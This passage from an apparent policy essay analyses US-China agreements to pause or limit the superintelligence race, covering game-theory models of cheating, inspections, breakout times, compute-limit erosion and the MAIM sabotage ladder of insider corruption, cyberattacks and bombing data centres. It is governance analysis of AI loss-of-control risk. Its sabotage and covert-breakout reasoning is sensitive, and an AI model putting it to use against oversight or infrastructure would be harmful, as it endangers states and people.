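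The risk of losing control of the AI makes cheating less tempting. Suppose a hurried breakout has a 30% chance of ending that way, and the state values that outcome at −100. B then falls from 100 to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, which is no more than the agreement is worth, so any chance of getting caught makes cheating the worse choice. But if the state values victory at 1,000, the same risk only reduces B to 670, and inspectors would still have to catch 91% of attempts. Such a state would have to value losing control at about −2,200 before the risk alone removed the temptation.

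A lot therefore depends on whether superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that it would. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If they are right, the figure of 1,000 is far too high, but a leader who believed in total victory would still act on it.

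### Fear that the other side is cheating

The model's most serious omission is suspicion. Suppose inspectors catch 60% of attempts, which makes cheating worth 28. A state that trusts its rival will keep the agreement, which is worth 40. But if falling victim to the rival's breakout is worth −100, the value of the agreement also drops to 28 once the state sees about a 9% chance of that happening. Both states might then start covert projects that neither wanted when they signed. (This calculation is rough, because a rival's project would also lower a state's own chance of winning.)

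The model also leaves out false alarms, and it treats each state as a single person who decides once. But a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than the next twenty, and companies have their own aims.

Game theorists distinguish two situations that can look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat, though both would be happier if neither did. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag and will go after a hare only if he expects the other to desert him. An AI agreement is a prisoner's dilemma if a state gains by cheating even when it knows its rival is honest, as happens in the model when B is 100 and nobody inspects. It becomes a stag hunt if inspectors catch more than half of all attempts to cheat,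 or if the fear of losing control is strong enough.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. If both are true, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

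In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state scores 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If p is the chance that the other side will show restraint, the expected score is 10p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

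The result depends heavily on the low score for racing alone. If that score were 9, each side would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would cooperate, and above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma that no amount of trust could solve. The danger to democracy is also a weak reason for Beijing to give racing alone a low score, and a weak one for an American leader who expected to be one of the few people in charge.

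Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose Washington believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if Washington holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. Inspections that cut the 20% to less than 10% would reverse the decision, even if Washington still had considerable doubt about China.

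### The leader and the laggard

Those examples treat the two states as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. Each state chooses to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory scores 1, and in the harshest version of the model a safe defeat scores 0.

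With evenly matched states and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three outcomes. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

A large lead changes this. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader will pause by itself once catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good. The laggard will keep racing until catastrophe is 3.7 times as bad, because a pause by the leader is its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. This suggests that Washington has good reason to want inspections in China even if American leaders have already decided to slow down.

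In this model, a pause delays the contest, but one side still wins, usually the one that was ahead. A pause therefore asks the laggard to accept a likely defeat in exchange for greater safety. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the laggard's threshold would fall from 3.7 to 2.3, so sharing the benefits could reduce the need for inspections.

Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because people are taking the danger more seriously. Their evidence is mostly Western, including American polls, open letters and President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked. It is weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the chance of victory.

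### Promises from a state that is about to win

Even perfect information about today's projects would not solve the commitment problem, which Fearon described in 1995 as one reason rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise restraint, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise later. Its rival may prefer to act while it still can.

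Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could make a binding promise, before it gained a decisive lead, to respect China's sovereignty and share the wealth from superintelligence, since ordinary international pressure would no longer work once it had that lead. He mentions the possibility of building the promise into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to create a successor without the same rule. To rely on this, China would have to inspect the training closely and trust alignment methods that do not yet work reliably.

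An agreement can reduce this problem by preventing anyone from gaining a decisive lead, or by transferring something valuable before anyone does. Chips in China, or part of the key to a model's weights, would be worth more to Beijing than a promise of future profits.

### Is China racing?

The commitment problem is most dangerous when a government believes it is about to fall hopelessly behind, so Beijing's view of the contest matters. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. Its government does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first, and there is nothing like the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They trace the idea of a race mainly to American sources, and much of the lobbying to technology companies with an interest in the outcome. They also doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were in a race,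 since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr interprets the reports on Chinese official thinking similarly. Most of these reports describe experts who expect a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. According to Delaney, influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

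The main evidence on the other side comes from business. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues note that opponents of a pause cite this announcement. Alibaba's ambitions are not state policy, but Beijing has not stopped them.

Public behaviour can't rule out a covert project. The open release of so many Chinese models is somewhat better evidence against one, since a government hoarding an advantage would probably forbid it. But a country that is behind also has commercial reasons to give its models away. The evidence may also be out of date. Rendall and colleagues warned in October 2026 that talk of a race could provoke one, and the American crackdown on chip smuggling and distillation a month later gave Beijing more reason to feel cornered.

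China is probably not racing to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to cheat on an agreement to get it, but it also has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Catching a state that cheats is useful only if someone can then stop its project. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war might be enough to enforce a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to break any treaty not backed by force, because armies want the capabilities it would ban.

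Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. A state would first spy on the project, then use insiders or hackers to quietly corrupt its training. If that failed, it could openly disable the cooling or power supply by cyberattack, and finally bomb the data centres. The researchers believe this is already the default, because large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long.

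They want governments to make the standoff safer by explaining their escalation steps to each other, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. The AI Futures Project's "mutually assured compute destruction" would apply a similar threat to data centres built under an agreement.

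Critics ask first what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example is a fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), considers this dangerously late, since progress might then be too fast for anyone to respond. Automation also advances gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. He also finds the argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal assumes.

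Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, on most forecasts, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a vague threat can deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no enemy has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because an attack on a power grid is a recognisable event, while nobody has yet treated AI's growing share of research as an act of war.

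It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Abecassis points out that developers can return to a saved copy of a model after an attack, and that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

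Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because defending against it takes money and time away from research. A delay could matter a great deal when the two countries' models are only months apart. But if each side delayed the other equally, the leader would keep its lead.

The greatest doubt is whether a government would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think Beijing might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. Wildeford and Delaney also list the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear trigger, an obvious culprit and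 near-certain retaliation, and find most of them missing or uncertain for AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong test because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. They compare it to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. That is partly true, but a standing threat to attack on uncertain evidence would add to the danger. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

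Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but a 25% chance is worth taking seriously, even though it is too low to rely on.

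RAND researchers prefer to make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to strike each other's AI projects, while watching each other closely and protecting their own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening. Some of this conflicts with shared control, because Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing data centres, as a cheating state would.

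A treaty would solve part of the trigger problem, because governments can judge whether a cluster is unregistered much more easily than whether a research project has become too autonomous. MIRI's essay similarly recommends an earlier red line, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a last resort for enforcing a treaty than as a substitute for one, though a government would still have to find a site before sabotaging it.

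### Sanctions, chips and shared benefits

Milder penalties are easier to carry out, so a state thinking of cheating is more likely to believe they would be imposed. Trade sanctions are the most familiar, but they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, even though its economy is tiny. Sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed them almost as much, and would take years to have their full effect, while a hidden project might need only months.

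Cutting off a state's supply of chips is a more precise threat. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply chain so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. But a state that cheated would keep the chips it already had. If chips last four years and a country's stock is evenly spread in age, a complete cut-off would remove about a quarter of its compute in the first year. The threat is also one-sided, and even against China it has little force until an agreement lets China buy the best chips.

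Losing shared benefits can be the fastest of these penalties. If a country's hospitals and companies depend on models that run in jointly controlled data centres, the other members can cut off access the same day without using force. MIRI's essay also describes combining threats with shared benefits as promising. But a state whose breakout has succeeded no longer needs anyone else's models. Like the other two penalties, this one deters a government that expects to be caught but has little effect on one that is confident of winning.

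### What each design changes

The designs for shared control affect the terms of the model in different ways.

| Design | V: value of keeping the deal | B: value of a successful breakout | q: chance of catching it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority on the 1946 model | Leased chips and licensed models | High for a host that seizes a data centre with the weights inside | Raised, because any unlicensed cluster is a violation |
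| MAGIC | Benefits, but perhaps after a long wait | Lower for outsiders, who start with weak models; high for an insider who steals the weights | Raised only if monitoring reaches fairly small clusters |
| Intelsat for AGI | High for the United States, modest for China | Lower if kill switches and split keys work | Depends on methods the draft treaty does not specify |
| OpenSeek | High for China; less clear for the United States | Lower, because the other side has the same model | Raised inside the laboratory, but not outside it |
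| Inspection agency | Legal access to chips | Hardly changed | Raised for large declared training runs |
| MIRI's halt | Mainly safety | Slower to achieve, but with no lawful competitor close behind | Raised for chips, much less for research |
| Plan A | High, because AI keeps improving | Lower for a small hidden project; high for an open exit unless the new data centres are destroyed | Raised if the search finds nearly all the chips |

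A halt would make a breakout slow, which would give inspectors more time, but a state that succeeded would face rivals that had not advanced. With OpenSeek, the joint laboratory, a state that cheated would start from an excellent model, but its rival would have the same model, so the cheating state's lead would be smaller and less decisive.

Plan A relies mostly on q to deter cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would have a 10% chance of success. If every failed attempt were exposed, and V and P stayed at 40 and −20, a state would do better by cheating only if it valued success at more than 580, which is over 14 times as much as it valued the agreement.

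The United States and China would also need different inducements. The United States has a fair chance of winning a race, so it will value an agreement highly only if it fears war or losing control. China has more to gain from access to chips and models. But supplying chips would both raise V and lower q, because a country that buys more of them can run a faster covert project. Access to models in someone else's data centre is a safer reward, although it would still allow distillation.

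## Whether agreements can keep pace with AI progress

Inspections and penalties help only if governments agree on them in time and then act on a warning before a cheating state has finished. International institutions have often been slow at both.

### How long institutions take

The table shows the time from the first public proposal for each arrangement to the start of its main work. START is the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty.

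| Arrangement | Proposal | Agreement in force | Main work begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | May 1961 | August 1964 | April 1965 (first satellite) | Almost 4 years |
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | August 1957 (first accelerator) | Almost 8 years |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 1962 (first inspections) | More than 8 years |
| START | May 1982 | December 1994 | March 1995 (first inspections) | Almost 13 years |

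Intelsat was the fastest partly because its members signed temporary rules and left the hardest questions for later. Comsat, the American member, had also ordered the first satellite before the members signed. START was delayed for more than three years after its signing because the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving missiles in three newly independent states besides Russia.

Diplomats discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing, at UN talks in November 2026, to start drafting rules. They gave themselves until 2028 and did not commit to making the rules binding. The 128 countries in the relevant convention decide by consensus, so any one can block a text, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Washington and Beijing could avoid that problem by negotiating only with each other, but START, a nuclear arms treaty between just the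 United States and the Soviet Union, still took nine years to negotiate.

Institutions can also be slow to act once they exist. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in September 2007, but the IAEA's Board did not find Syria in breach until June 2011.

### How long a breakout takes

Breakout time is how long a state that starts to cheat needs to reach a decisive capability. Suppose a covert project has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a Chinese one. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take

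10^27 / (1.5 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^6 seconds

or about 19 days, compared with 290 days on 100,000 H100s.

But a single training run is only part of a breakout. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists other work that makes models more capable, including experimenting with new methods, producing and filtering training data, and running existing models to help with both. Some experiments and large training runs fail. The finished model then needs chips to run on before it can do anything decisive.

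A decisive model might also need more than 10^27 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The last column of the table therefore assumes the whole effort takes ten times as much compute as the single run.

| Who breaks out | H100-equivalents | One run of 10^27 FLOP | A programme of 10^28 FLOP |
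|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| A covert project of the median size | 1.5 million | 19 days | 6 months |
| China, openly, with its whole estimated stock | 2 million | 14 days | 5 months |
| The United States, openly, with its whole estimated stock | 12 million | 2.4 days | 24 days |

Six months is long enough to inspect a suspicious site and shut it down only if the rules for doing so already exist, because negotiating them would take far longer. A state could also skip much of those six months by starting from a copy of a lawful frontier model.

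A successful breakout would be hard to undo. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of the finished model. Since the model might need only a few chips to run, inspectors would then have to watch even small clusters.

### Limits that loosen by themselves

A fixed limit on training compute weakens as training methods improve. If methods become r times as efficient each year, then after t years a limit of L FLOP allows models that would originally have needed L × r^t FLOP. With r = 3, the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would, after three years, allow models that originally needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

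A factor of three was a common estimate in 2024, but newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' test results with their training compute and estimates a factor of about six, or nine for the models with the most efficient methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the figure is between two and fifty.

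| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 limit admits after three years | Time until it admits what takes 10^27 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 3 years |
| 50 times | 1.25 × 10^29 | 1.8 years |

If AI training became ten times more efficient each year, MIRI's limit would be about as permissive after three years as MacAskill's is now. To keep it as strict as it was at the start, regulators would have to lower it to 10^21 FLOP by then. One H100 can perform that much computation in a month, so inspectors would have to track individual chips. Barnett thinks that without restrictions on research like those in MIRI's draft, governments could probably hold AI back for only a few months.

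Hardware also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At MIRI's price of roughly a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a training run of 10^27 FLOP costs about a billion dollars today. If hardware prices keep falling at that rate and training becomes ten times more efficient each year, an equally capable model would cost less than $500,000 to train in three years, which many companies and universities could afford.

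A limit might erode more slowly than this, because some improvements work best in large training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments in which replacing an older design with the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. Developers held below a limit would get less from such improvements. The same research implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of only 2.2 a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, close to the size that MIRI would allow. But it extrapolated from much smaller runs, left out later stages of training, and did not test the effect of better data, which may account for most of the recent progress.

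Distillation is one source of better data. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing large models, so developers below the limit could train their models on the outputs of models far above it unless inspectors stopped them.

### When AI does the research

AI that automates AI research could shorten both the useful life of a limit and a state's breakout time. If it made methods improve three times as fast, a limit would erode as much in one year as it otherwise would in three.

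The covert project in the table needs about 193 days to complete its programme of 10^28 FLOP if its methods stay the same. If they improve tenfold a year, it needs about 126 days. If automation triples the speed of improvement, so that a year's progress takes four months, it needs about 81 days. These figures assume that the project can use each improvement immediately.

There is good evidence that AI is doing more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers thought its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, though they probably overestimated. In April 2026, the model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. At OpenAI, the share of research compute spent running coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. In an open-ended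 safety project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time.

It is less clear that progress as a whole has sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation. But IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Both accounts may be right, because Amodei can see unreleased models that outside testers can't, and the speedup he describes had only just begun in August.

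Whether AI progress can feed on itself depends largely on how quickly extra research effort runs into diminishing returns. In the usual model, it can if doubling all the research effort to date more than doubles efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. In Epoch AI's review, Ho leans against an explosion in progress because many improvements seem to require larger training runs as well as more researchers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises another doubt, that millions of virtual researchers might struggle to divide their work and combine the results.

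Even so, Ho estimates a roughly 15% chance that efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a single year once AI research is automated. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then allow models that take 10^29 FLOP to train today. That risk is large enough that anyone drafting a fixed limit should consider it.

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, projects in a simple forecast that more than 99% of the tasks will be automated by 2032. If Washington and Beijing proposed an institution today, it would begin work in late 2030 on Intelsat's timetable and in late 2039 on START's. AI could help engineers build inspection equipment sooner, but it would do less to speed up ratification or make the two governments trust each other.

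### What partial slowdowns buy

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimated this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimated delay in capabilities is so short because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and those improvements will make up for most of the lost time once training starts.

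Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table compares these measures with stronger ones.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
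| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones | Lifland |
| 15% cap on the share of compute used to improve capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |
| US-China agreement in the Plan A scenario | 10 years to superintelligence | AI Futures Project |

All these figures come from the same group, and the last comes from a story rather than a model. Gould and Bostock also used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), so their similar results are not independent confirmation. They explain that a waiting period achieves little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. A cap on compute has a larger effect because it limits the research itself. In Larsen and Dean's example,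 a company initially spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean favour combining a cap, which takes effect immediately, with a waiting period, whose effect builds up over time.

Who slows down matters as much as how. If two companies are level and one stops all its work for six weeks, the frontier hardly slows, because the other carries on, unless it was relying on the first company's discoveries. If the company that stops has a six-week lead, it can delay the frontier by up to six weeks, but after that its rival is level and a further pause achieves nothing. A joint delay can last much longer because nobody loses their place. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which employees of AI companies asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to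 slow down alone.

A whole country has more room to slow down than one company does. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, American laboratories could work at little more than half speed and still keep up with China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect, as Kokotajlo does, that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers.

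Slowing AI progress to half speed for two years would yield one extra year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Because that is much longer than the American lead, he thinks it probably requires China's agreement. Amodei is more hopeful about what American rules can achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also supports coordination with China.

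### Deciding faster

An agreement can let its members change its limits without a new treaty. Under the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The change binds every member about six months later, including those that voted against it. Originally, the majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. A similar requirement for AI, based on compute, would give the United States a veto, but not China. Without that requirement, other countries could outvote both. MIRI's draft prevents this by requiring both countries' consent to any permanent change, but either could then keep an outdated limit in place.

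If the limit fell on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop it, neither could block a reduction alone. But the schedule would need a good forecast of efficiency gains. If it was based on a tenfold yearly gain and the real gain was twofold, the limit would be 125 times too strict after three years. If it was based on a threefold yearly gain and the real gain was tenfold, the limit would be 37 times too loose. A technical body could correct the schedule every few months, but the members would argue over who appointed its experts.

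In an emergency, someone must be able to act within days. Amodei would let an expert agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and the director in MIRI's draft could tighten limits for thirty days without anyone's approval. Thirty days would outlast a 19-day training run but not a six-month programme, so Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on what came next. They could end a halt but not prevent one. Meanwhile, an unelected official whom the public could not directly remove could stop work worth billions of dollars. Publishing the reasons and having judges review the decision quickly would help, though some secrecy would be lost.

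An automatic halt would take effect without anyone having to decide at the time. IFP proposes a milder approach in which the government sets thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move compute into serving customers or safety research. An international version could stop new training whenever inspectors lost track of a set number of chips.

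The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism. If a party complained that Iran was breaking the deal, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no veto could protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that removing a great power's veto does not guarantee that it will comply.

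False alarms would also be expensive. If chips cost $30,000 each and last four years, idling all the American ones would waste about $250 million a day. Stopping only new training would cost much less, since customers could keep using existing models. But a government that could fake an alarm could stop its rival's work whenever it liked.

Governments can save the most time by drafting agreements before a crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they needed only six months to bring a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents into force, partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on the subject. But that treaty required little more than prompt warnings, and a treaty limiting AI training would also need working inspections. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to start publishing audited accounts of how they use their compute, because a tested reporting system would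 make later rules quicker to write.

Another argument for starting early is that governments may be unable to undo some developments later. Barnett classes a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, but efficiency gains and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI eventually and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

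Preparing a text in advance raises a problem of legitimacy, because a few experts and companies would probably write it and a frightened legislature might get only days to read it. An American president could bypass the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president could drop it just as quickly. Washington and Beijing could instead approve the text before a crisis, with time for a proper debate, and leave only its activation for later. But if activation required both to agree that the crisis had arrived, either could still block the agreement when the other most needed it.
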